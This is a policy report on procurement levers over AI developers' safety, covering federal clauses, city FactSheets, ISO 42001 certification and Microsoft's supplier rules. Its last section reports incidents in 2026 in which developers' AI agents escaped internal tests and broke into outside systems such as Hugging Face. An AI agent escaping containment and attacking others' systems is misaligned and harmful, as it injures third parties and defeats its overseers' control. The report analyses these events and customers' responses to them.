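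GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, so it is hard to tell which comments caused a particular change. GSA did not grant Palantir's request to withdraw the rule altogether, and the clause still overrides commercial terms. But suppliers got GSA to remove or soften many of the terms that would have burdened them most. They had leverage over the government because GSA wanted products that they already sold to other customers.

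### When voluntary testing becomes a condition of sale

Tillipman (2026) thinks federal purchasing could influence safety during development more than the GSA clause does. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* examines an executive order on evaluating frontier models, which Trump signed in early June. The order directs officials to set up classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

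That assurance came out of a dispute within the industry and the White House. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected. Some feared that evaluation would slow US developers in the race with China, or that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice.

Tillipman argues that this could happen through purchasing, even if the government never issues a licence. Congress could make participation a condition of federal sales. It did something similar with Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Other large buyers began asking for the same evidence of accessibility, and vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than separate versions for government and business.

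The executive branch could also act without Congress, as it has with the "unbiased AI" rules. The Department of Energy has made compliance with those rules material to a supplier's eligibility for contracts and payment, and its clause applies to subcontractors at every level. A national security memorandum issued within days of the June order goes further. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

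Even a single agency could put pressure on suppliers, without making the evaluation compulsory, by giving higher scores to bids built on models that had gone through it. Suppliers would start to take part to avoid losing bids, and the agency could later make the evaluation a minimum requirement. Agencies would have good reason to do this, because most cannot test a frontier model themselves and no official wants to have chosen a model that causes a major cyber incident. Tillipman points to FedRAMP, which grew from guidance into a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government.

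The clause could affect even developers that never sign a federal contract. A contractor that falsely certifies its compliance can face a claim under the False Claims Act, so it has a strong reason to demand matching promises from the company that supplies its model.

Developers' reactions fit this account, but they do not prove it. OpenAI said within days that it would take part, and Anthropic praised the order. But since 2024 both companies had already been giving the Commerce Department's testing centre access to models before release. They could also hope to help write the new rules and head off compulsory ones, as Tillipman acknowledges. The "unbiased AI" rules are mixed evidence too. They went from an executive order to GSA's first draft in about eight months, as one would expect from her argument, but GSA then cut them back under pressure.

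Still, early access is one of the few development-safety demands that developers would probably accept from a government buyer. If the government tests a model while the developer completes its own checks, the burden on the developer is small, so even modest federal sales might justify it. The benefit to the government would also be limited. Tillipman describes the designation as a risk label rather than a seal of approval, and a developer could accept the evaluation without promising to fix the problems found or delay the release.

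She objects mainly to the secrecy. Outsiders cannot see the threshold for a covered model, and a developer has no right to the results and no clear way to challenge a designation that might affect its sales. She proposes that the Commerce Department's centre publish a common method and let accredited outside assessors carry out tests, with the NSA contributing classified details separately. This would keep the test questions secret while letting suppliers and courts understand the standard.

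In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, proposed the more direct approach of making safety review a condition of federal contracts. Outsiders could examine an explicit condition more easily than a preference hidden in bid scoring. The condition would also be more exposed to the objections about China and licensing, because a developer could not decline the review and keep its federal business. The order Trump signed a few weeks later left participation voluntary.

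## Cities and states that share their AI purchasing terms

American cities and states also buy AI, but none can threaten a developer as the Pentagon did, and many have no staff who know what to ask a vendor. Hundreds of them now share vendor questions and contract terms through the GovAI Coalition, which San José, California, started in 2023.

### The coalition and its members

San José's privacy staff found companies reluctant to explain how their products used data, and other governments had the same trouble. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, about 50 agencies met in November 2023 and published their first templates the following March. Carnegie Endowment (2024) counted more than 150 member agencies at that point. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) put the number at more than 900.

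The GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* page lists over 600 member agencies, including New York City, Chicago, Los Angeles County and California's Live Oak Cemetery District. The coalition has less purchasing power than its size suggests, because each agency still decides what to buy and on what terms. Even if 900 agencies each spent a hypothetical $100,000 a year on Claude, the total of $90 million would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue run rate.

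Companies can join too, but they must stay out of activities involving procurement so that they aren't disqualified from bidding later. In April 2026 San José's city council voted to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* reported that a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation would pay for the change and that the new body planned to raise money from events, training and private sponsors. If those sponsors include AI vendors, the coalition may find it harder to make demands of them.

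### What a supplier fills in and signs

The GovAI Coalition's main form for vendors is the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. On it, a vendor describes what its product does, what data it was trained on and whether that data was legally obtained. The vendor also reports the product's accuracy, its biases, the conditions in which it performs badly, and whether customers can stay on an older model after an update. It must also state whether anyone independent has studied the system and whether the agency can see the results.

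Almost all of this concerns deployment safety. The form has no question about how a developer protects a model's weights from theft, whether it tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, or how it decides a model is ready for release.

To enter the GovAI Coalition's registry, a vendor also pledges to follow the coalition's responsible AI practices and keep its FactSheets up to date. The pledge gives an individual city little to enforce. The coalition's Vendor Agreement is stronger because an agency can attach it to a contract as a legal addendum, which binds the vendor once it signs. Its requirements include having a plan for AI incidents, fixing the problems they reveal, and giving the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*).

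The GovAI Coalition soon realized that many vendors sell products built on another developer's model. Its policy committee was already revising the agreement to cover these cases by June 2024, according to slides from a coalition meeting that month (GovAI Coalition, 2024).

### What vendors disclose

The FactSheet is only useful if vendors give informative answers, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that most did not. The researchers collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two of them scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

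Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets earned the top score for this. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that its system had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets reported no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the vendors that reported results had tested its product on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not easily compare one product with another.

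These scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. The sample is also small. The researchers volunteered for the coalition and worked closely with it, which might have made them more sympathetic to the form, but their findings are critical of the form.

The interviews help explain the thin answers. Vendors treat completed FactSheets as advertising because the coalition publishes them in a searchable registry. They also worry about competitors, because public-records laws let outsiders request documents that a company gives to a government. One vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act.

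Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. An agency can follow up a vague answer, and a vendor that trusts the agency may tell it more in private. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone and recommend adding independent audits and trials. This is sensible advice for an agency that wants to understand a product, but it gives the agency leverage only if someone there can stop the purchase when the answers stay vague.

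### How cities actually buy AI

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for a study they presented at the 2025 ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. They found participants through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more specialist staff than most.

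In a formal tender, a city publishes its requirements, staff score the proposals, and lawyers negotiate a contract with the winner. The FactSheet and the Vendor Agreement fit easily into this process. But cities get a lot of their AI in other ways. Employees can buy a subscription with a government purchasing card if the price is below a set threshold, or use a free tool. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Companies and universities also donate systems. In many cities the procurement department never sees these acquisitions, and the city accepts the vendor's standard terms.

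A city can also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has already signed, often without negotiating new terms. The coalition encourages this through Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub*, a shared library of AI contracts. Every city that copies a contract gets the protection of the coalition's addendum if the original includes it, and probably goes without it otherwise.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a formal tender, though they did not count purchases, so the share is uncertain. Vendors also add AI features to software that cities already use under contracts signed years earlier. Employees described struggling to turn off these features in software their cities could not do without.

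Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. Most cities that used the coalition's templates planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. Some members also write their own terms. San Francisco added AI provisions to its standard contract template in January 2026. Local terms may suit a city better, but they weaken the coalition's leverage, because a vendor that faces dozens of slightly different demands has less reason to change its product to meet any of them.

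### Refusals and lost sales

Vendors often refused the cities' requests for information. Some would not say whether they would train their models on city data, and others would not break down their accuracy figures by demographic group. They frequently said the information was their intellectual property.

At least one vendor lost a sale because it refused to share information about its model. An official whom the study calls Rebecca decided against a purchase after the vendor told her that basic information about the model's performance was "proprietary". She could refuse because her medium-sized city required every AI purchase to pass a review. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. In other cities, reviewers had no power to block a purchase, and many deals went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

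No frontier developer is known to have lost a sale this way, though the study does not name Rebecca's vendor. It is also unclear whether any frontier developer has accepted the coalition's terms. The June 2024 slides list the first 13 vendors to complete FactSheets. Most are specialist firms such as Citibot and CivCheck, and none is a frontier developer. By August 2025 the GovAI Coalition (2025) had more than 50 FactSheets, but its presentation did not list the vendors. Every vendor whose staff Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had 200 employees or fewer. A large developer could still have signed the addendum with an individual city without a public announcement.

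The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that states require a completed fact sheet before they award or renew a contract, which would give vendors a reason to fill it out. Vendors might still answer vaguely unless the state also set a minimum standard for the answers. City staff told Johnson and colleagues that they lacked such standards. One privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for performance statistics but didn't know which numbers were good enough.

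The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* guide warns that unrealistic demands about transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A city that needs the product may then drop its demands.

### California and the European Union

California has the buying power of a large state and has written its own terms. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to develop guidelines for buying generative AI. Such an order binds only the agencies, so a supplier's duties come from its contract.

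The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) supply wording for AI purchasing contracts. Under one provision, the state may add its own data, including confidential data, to the training data a contractor provides, and keeps ownership of what it adds. The provisions bind the contractor once an agency puts them in a contract, but they bind the model's developer directly only if the developer is the contractor. Otherwise, to bind the developer, the contractor would have to write matching duties into its own agreement with the developer.

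The European Union's model clauses work in a similar way. The Public Buyers Community, a European Commission initiative, wrote them for public bodies that buy AI. They largely follow the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. Public bodies do not have to use the clauses, and JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* explains that they bind a supplier only if they are included in the contract. The parties can also change the wording.

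The Public Buyers Community's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023), an early draft, defines the supplier as whoever provides the system to the public body "under its own trademark or name". Before delivery, the supplier must ensure that a risk management system for the product has been set up and documented. A software company that sells a chatbot under its own brand is therefore the supplier, and has to answer for risks in the underlying model even if a frontier developer built it.

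The Public Buyers Community updated the EU model clauses for AI procurement in March 2025. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells called the changes minor and complained that the accompanying commentary gave buyers little help fitting the clauses into a full contract.

### Why the city has no contract with the developer

All these terms apply through a public body's contract with its direct supplier. For a product built on a frontier model, that supplier is usually a software company. A contract generally gives rights only to the parties that sign it, so the city has no claim against the developer. The city may not know which model it is using, and the software company might switch to a cheaper one the following year. The federal clause partly addresses this problem by passing duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

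A city deals directly with an AI developer when an employee signs up for ChatGPT, but cities tend not to negotiate such cheap purchases, so the developer's standard terms apply. When a city does negotiate, it is often with a software company that has little influence over the developer.

Suppose a city wants an AI assistant that checks building-permit applications, and a software company with 30 employees offers one built on a frontier model, which the company accesses through a cloud platform. The city sends the company a FactSheet that includes the question "Under what conditions has the system been tested?"

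The company can describe its own tests, perhaps on a few hundred old applications, but it can't tell the city whether the model's developer tested the model for dangerous behaviour before release, or what those tests found. Vendors in this position told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't give information about models such as GPT-4 because they had no access to it. Some suggested that the FactSheet let them select a common model from a list, since "everyone is using GPT". The city would then know which developer to ask, but the developer would have no duty to reply.

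The software company could ask the cloud platform, but the contract between them gives the city no right to an answer. The platform may also have little to offer beyond what the developer has already published.

The developer has the test results and may have published a report on them. The software company can attach that report to its FactSheet, but the developer chose what to include. To get more, the software company would need a right to the results in its own contract, and a firm with 30 employees spends too little to win one. The city's enforceable rights therefore end with the software company, two steps short of the developer.

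The Commerce Department's testing centre works more directly with developers. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the centre early access to their models, although it has fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority. The city is not a party to these arrangements either, so it has no right to see the centre's findings.

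## ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a condition of sale

A small software company can't make a frontier developer share its internal test results, and many cities couldn't judge the results if they had them. Certification can address both problems, because one outside auditor examines the developer and every customer can rely on the same certificate. DQS, which sells such audits, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first AI management standard that companies can be certified against. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023).

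The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to govern its work on AI. According to Standards Australia's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products. The auditor examines how the organisation manages its AI work and does not test its models.

### What the standard requires

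ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO's other management standards, with its requirements set out in seven clauses. A company first decides what its management system covers and whom its AI affects. Senior managers then adopt a policy and assign responsibilities, and the company assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people and society. The remaining clauses require the company to provide trained staff, carry out its plans, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

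An annex adds 38 controls in nine areas, including data, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control calls for a way to report concerns about the company's AI. The law firm Michalsons notes that companies are also expected to justify developing an AI system and to document their design choices. A company may leave out a control if it explains why in a statement of applicability.

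A certified company keeps a lot of discretion. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Suppose two developers test whether their new models help people write malicious software. One refuses to release a model that gives any real help, while the other accepts a moderate amount. Both could pass the audit if they assessed the risk, followed their own procedures and kept records.

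### Who carries out the audits

A company hires a certification body to audit it, because ISO does not certify companies itself. The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor usually reviews documents to see whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor uses interviews and records to check that staff do what the documents describe. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

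A national accreditation body can assess a certifier and confirm that it is competent to issue certificates. Companies sometimes confuse accreditation with certification. Salesforce, for example, announced that it had achieved ISO 42001 "accreditation" when it had obtained a certificate. The difference matters to buyers because a certifier without accreditation can also issue a convincing certificate.

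In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this is a "new certification market". AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic all announced their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Their auditors may have been competent, but customers can reasonably ask whether those certifiers have since met the newer requirements.

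### Which AI companies hold certificates

Google Cloud announced its certification on 18 December 2024, a month after AWS (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Anthropic announced its own on 13 January 2025, naming Schellman as its certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as Schellman's accreditor (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI lists ISO 42001 among its accreditations.

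| Company | Scope, as the company describes it | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Bedrock also sells other developers' models, and AWS does not control how they train them |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Whether the scope includes Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Whether the scope includes models that are not yet on sale |
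| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Who issued the certificate, and when |
| Salesforce | Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI | Which developers' models these products run on |

Anthropic's announcement does not list the products covered. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and directs users of its consumer products to a separate page.

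OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the company is certified to ISO 42001. It says that it holds "certifications" for its information security and privacy systems, but for ISO 42001 it says only that it "maintains" an AI management system. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) matches its enterprise products with three audit programmes, none of which is ISO 42001. OpenAI may well have a certificate, but a buyer that makes certification a condition of sale should ask to see it.

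### Microsoft's supplier programme

Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle Microsoft's personal or confidential data or use AI systems in their work for the company. New suppliers must meet the programme's requirements before they can start work, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page.

Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), each supplier fills in a profile of the work it wants to do, which determines what the supplier must prove. A supplier of AI systems must attest that it meets Microsoft's data protection requirements, including Section K, which covers AI. It must also provide independent assurance on Section K, either by paying an assessor to check its compliance or by submitting an ISO 42001 certificate. Microsoft marks suppliers green or red, and its purchasing software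 checks for green status before an order can go ahead. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline for its annual attestation turns red and can't receive new orders covered by the programme.

Microsoft accepts ISO 42001 but does not require it. The rule covers "publishers" of AI, which expressly include suppliers of large language models, and "deployers", which integrate or run AI systems for Microsoft. The guide has no exemption for frontier developers, but Microsoft would find it much harder to turn away the maker of a leading model than a small software firm, because it sells leading models to its own cloud customers.

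The current version of Section K (Microsoft, 2026) requires suppliers to have an incident plan that covers how long it would take to restore an earlier version of the system or switch off a feature. Suppliers must also document their defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and against tampering with training data. If a system proves unfit for an intended use, the supplier must fix the problem, discontinue the system, or withdraw that use and warn customers. Most of these requirements concern deployment safety, because they centre on the intended uses of a system that Microsoft is buying.

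An earlier version of Microsoft's requirements, issued in October 2024, also obliged suppliers to carry out red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to address the vulnerabilities before deployment (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft dropped this requirement in March 2026. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) describes the update as mostly consolidation and refinement, but lists red teaming among the removed requirements and gives no reason. Suppliers must still assess risks and keep evidence of testing, so many will probably continue red teaming, but they no longer have to promise Microsoft that they will do it and address the vulnerabilities before deployment.

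Microsoft also relaxed its position on the certificate itself. The previous edition of its guide made ISO 42001 compulsory for "sensitive uses", such as credit scoring, medical diagnosis and systems that could generate election disinformation. The current edition drops that category, along with a rule that Section K assessments must come from an assessor on Microsoft's preferred list. At the same time, Microsoft extended independent assurance to deployers as well as publishers, so more suppliers now have to provide evidence, although ISO 42001 certification, the most demanding form, is optional.

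### Do customers demand it?

Microsoft's guide is good evidence that at least one very large buyer uses the standard. Claims of wider demand are easier to find than rules from other buyers. Schellman reported in January 2026 that interest in certification had "surged" over the past year, but it sells certification and did not name a buyer that required it. Aona AI, another vendor, predicts that some procurement processes "may increasingly require or prefer" the standard.

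Anthropic hoped that certification would give its partners and the public further assurance, and it did not claim that customers had asked for it. Customers may have asked privately, and a developer might also get certified early because it expects them to ask. Anthropic's certificate came 14 months before Microsoft's current rules, so those rules can't have prompted it.

European public buyers may start to refer to the standard more often. iTeh Standards lists a Slovenian edition, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), and the "EN" in its title indicates that ISO 42001 has become a European standard. But as Aona AI points out, a certificate does not automatically show that a company complies with the EU AI Act.

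### How to read a certificate

In an invented example, a hospital group wants to license a scheduling assistant from a company called Larkfield AI. Larkfield's sales team sends an ISO 42001 certificate issued to Larkfield AI Ltd in Dublin. It covers "the development and operation of Larkfield Assist for business customers" and expires in May 2028.

The hospital group should first compare the name on the certificate with the name on its draft contract. The contract is with Larkfield AI Inc., the American parent company. If the certificate covers only the Irish subsidiary, the auditor may never have examined the company that will be bound by the contract.

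The scope comes next, and it may be on a later page. A certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued to Google under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, names Google LLC on the front and gives the limits of the scope on the back. Larkfield's certificate covers the assistant the hospitals want but not an experimental agent that Larkfield's salespeople have offered as a free extra, so the certificate is no reason to trust the agent.

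The hospital group then needs the statement of applicability, because the certificate may give only the statement's date. For example, an information security certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google refers to a statement dated 11 August 2023. Larkfield's statement shows that Larkfield excluded several controls on training data because it licenses a finished model from a frontier developer. That reason is legitimate, but it means Larkfield's certification audit did not check those controls for the model the assistant depends on. The hospitals would have to ask for the developer's certificate as well.

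The group should also look up the certifier in the accreditation body's register and confirm that it is accredited for ISO 42001, since it might be accredited only for older standards, such as ISO 9001. Finally, the group should ask for the result of the latest surveillance audit, because a certificate can look valid until 2028 even if the auditor found serious problems last month.

Even a certificate that passes all these checks proves less than a buyer might assume. EY CertifyPoint warns on Google's ISO 9001 quality certificate that, because auditors work from samples, it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". ISO 42001 is a different standard, but its auditors also work from samples and examine a management system.

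### Questions the certificate leaves open

The Larkfield certificate would help the hospitals more than the public. Its most obvious gap for development safety is dangerous capabilities. A certified developer has a procedure for assessing risk, but the certificate does not show whether the developer tested a model for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, what the tests found, or what result would have been unacceptable. To find out, a buyer would need the test report and the developer's thresholds.

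Protection of model weights falls mainly under security audits, which have their own scopes. OpenAI's certificate under ISO 27001, the standard for information security management, covers the systems that support its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. A customer can't tell from that description whether the auditor examined the computers that hold an unreleased model. A management certificate also doesn't establish whether the defences would stop a well-funded foreign intelligence service or only an ordinary criminal.

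ISO 42001 could cover a developer's internal use of its own models, because the standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it. But the developer chooses the scope of the certification, and if it includes only commercial products, the auditor may never ask what an unreleased model is allowed to do on the company's own network. A buyer concerned about internal use should ask for a scope that names internal research and engineering.

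The standard also requires a company to assign responsibilities, but it doesn't specify who can stop a release. A developer could meet this requirement by appointing a safety officer whose advice the chief executive is free to ignore. Microsoft's Section K calls for a designated person or team with documented authority over compliance, but that authority need not include the power to stop a release.

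### Foundation or box to tick

Supporters of certification can reasonably argue that it lays the groundwork for stricter demands. A developer that has gone through the audit has assigned responsibility for AI risks, kept records and let outsiders inspect them. If a customer later asks for evidence about dangerous capabilities, the developer has staff responsible for answering and records to search. ISO/IEC 42006 is a sign that the auditing profession is developing too. A small vendor, like those that struggled with the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets, might first write down how its product was tested when it prepares for the audit.

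Microsoft's programme only partly supports the argument that early demands make later ones easier. Microsoft extended independent assurance to deployers, which fits the argument, but dropped red teaming in the same update. Suppliers that already have the staff and records in place can meet a stricter demand more easily, but someone at the buyer still has to want it.

The same programme shows how certification can become a formality. Microsoft accepts an ISO 42001 certificate in place of an independent assessment of Section K because it considers the two a close match. Yet Section K covers how quickly a supplier can switch off a feature, while ISO 42001 leaves the choice of controls largely to the company. A certified supplier still attests that it meets Section K, but an outsider may never have checked its answer on that point. Suppliers that choose the assessment must fix every failure before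 the assessor's letter goes to Microsoft, but the manager placing the order sees a green status and may never learn what the failures were.

Certification does little to distinguish frontier developers from one another. Anthropic and Google have certificates, and OpenAI claims to meet the standard, so a buyer that made ISO 42001 a condition of sale would put little new pressure on any of the three. The requirement would mostly affect small suppliers, for whom the cost of an audit is a larger share of revenue.

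There is no proof that certified AI companies behave differently. Anthropic's announcement describes the certificate as building on its existing safety work and does not identify any practice that changed because of the audit. In the clean surveillance audit at AWS, the auditor found that AWS still conformed to the standard. This does not show that its services cause less harm. A fair test would compare companies' incidents, security failures and release decisions before and after certification, and with those of similar companies that had no certificate. This would be difficult for frontier developers because there are only a few of them, the earliest certificates date from late 2024, and careful companies may be the most likely to seek certification.

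## What customers did after the safety failures of 2026

A buyer that relies on a certificate trusts an auditor's view of how a developer works. In 2026 buyers also had other evidence, because several safety failures became public and Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise. If customers punish careless developers, some sign of it should have appeared by the end of the year.

### What customers could see

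In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models without proven safety measures. According to TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*, the company replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026 with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, neither of which stops its work automatically. Anthropic argued that if it kept the commitment, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

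In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days. According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by late August that their agents had also escaped from tests and attacked companies, though nobody reported any damage. In September, the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its health websites in June.

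These incidents were all failures of development safety. The agents were running in the developers' own tests, and OpenAI said the models in the July test had fewer safeguards than its public products. A customer could reasonably conclude that the product it was paying for had not failed.

### Reactions to Anthropic's change of policy

TechTarget asked analysts and executives what chief information officers, who run companies' technology, should learn from Anthropic's change to its pledge. Dion Hinchliffe of Futurum Research said these officers wanted vendors with "durable governance principles". But he advised them to build their own safeguards and spread their risk across several models rather than press Anthropic to restore the pledge.

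Some customers had a reason to welcome the change. TechTarget pointed out that without automatic stops Anthropic could release more capable models sooner, though it expected customers to bear more of the risk. Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe, who has moved clients between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, said the choice depends on cost, the difficulty of switching, and risk.

Any reaction is hard to isolate because President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products three days later. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* reported that the State Department then replaced Claude in its internal chatbot with GPT-4.1, an outdated OpenAI model. The department was following a presidential order, so we can't infer anything about the pledge from its switch. More than a hundred enterprise customers raised doubts with Anthropic, but that is also weak evidence because they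 did so after the Pentagon's designation.

### Banks, security chiefs and insurers

The July breach changed how some large customers behaved. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reported that several large and mid-sized banks set up teams to study the escape and look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. Banks now limit how long an agent can work and keep passwords out of its reach. They are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent, and testing backup processes for work such as loan processing in case they have to disconnect one.

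One unnamed source said the breach had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. This is the best evidence of a commercial penalty, but it comes from one person, who gave no figures. The source linked the effect to tighter limits on the banks' own agents, not to cancelled contracts. Caution about all new models does little to reward the safer developer, because it reduces every developer's sales.

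Banks have been stricter with agents that outsiders bring in. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reported that JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo were rewriting their terms to restrict automated access to customers' accounts. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October, "You don't want rogue agents". These restrictions could make a developer's agents less useful and so less valuable. But the banks also have another motive, because they would lose deposits if agents moved customers' idle cash to accounts paying more interest.

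On 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an analysis that hundreds of chief information security officers had reviewed. Its checklist for organisations that run AI agents covers actions for the coming week, month and quarter, and recommends treating each agent as an insider with privileged but limited access.

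Of the advice given to customers, a law firm's came closest to asking for safer development. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, Kohel urged companies to seek a warranty that their supplier tests its models in audited, contained environments. He also recommended higher liability caps for containment failures and notice within 24 to 48 hours of a supplier detecting one. A developer that accepted these terms would have obligations to its customers after an escape like the one in July. But this is a lawyer's advice to potential clients, and it does not show that any buyer asked for or obtained such a warranty.

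The General Services Administration had a chance to make a similar demand in its final AI clause, which it published more than two months after the Hugging Face breach. But an escape from a developer's test into another company's systems would probably not trigger the clause's incident notice.

Insurers could pressure developers by charging more for cover, or refusing it, when a policyholder uses a riskier supplier. So far they have mostly clarified how existing cyber policies apply to AI, as Reuters found in August. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, reported in December that few insurers had adopted exclusions that would deny cover to a victim in Hugging Face's position. The firm expected brokers and policyholders to resist such exclusions fiercely.

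Some insurers had already become more cautious about other kinds of policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) noted that the body that drafts standard US policy wording released exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover in January, six months before the breach. After the breach, Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggested that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each of the policyholder's autonomous systems, and whether employees use unauthorised AI tools. The answers could tell an insurer a lot about how carefully a bank uses Claude, but nothing about how carefully Anthropic tests it.

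### Cancellations and changes of supplier

A handful of web searches found no reports of a customer cancelling or suspending a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic because of these events. This is weak evidence that customers did not react, because none of the searches specifically covered hospitals, and companies rarely announce that they have let a contract lapse or added a question to a supplier form.

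Companies do withdraw AI products when the harm falls on them. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* summarised a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications software company, from before the July breach. It found that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down an AI agent that dealt with their customers, most often because it had exposed customer data. The share was 81% among organisations with the most mature governance, perhaps because they notice more failures. Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject, but the contrast with how customers responded to the July breach is still striking.

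Hugging Face itself made one of the few documented changes of model after the breach. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safeguards blocked the work. It turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face switched because it needed a model with fewer restrictions, not to protest against unsafe development.

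Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase also use Chinese open-weight models, but they do so to save money. These models are 60% to 90% cheaper than the American alternatives, according to Straight Arrow News.

After the breach, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to develop open AI tools for cybersecurity, because they wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor. The alliance left OpenAI out, but its announced purpose was to share defensive tools, not to make OpenAI contain its tests better. Many of the same companies also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which OpenAI later signed.

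### Revenue after the breaches

OpenAI's sales appear to have grown rapidly over the same period. Press reports based on unnamed sources put its run rate above $40 billion on 13 August and near $70 billion on 29 September. A rise of about 75% in 47 days is so steep that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The September report was about annual recurring revenue, which usually counts only repeat business such as subscriptions.

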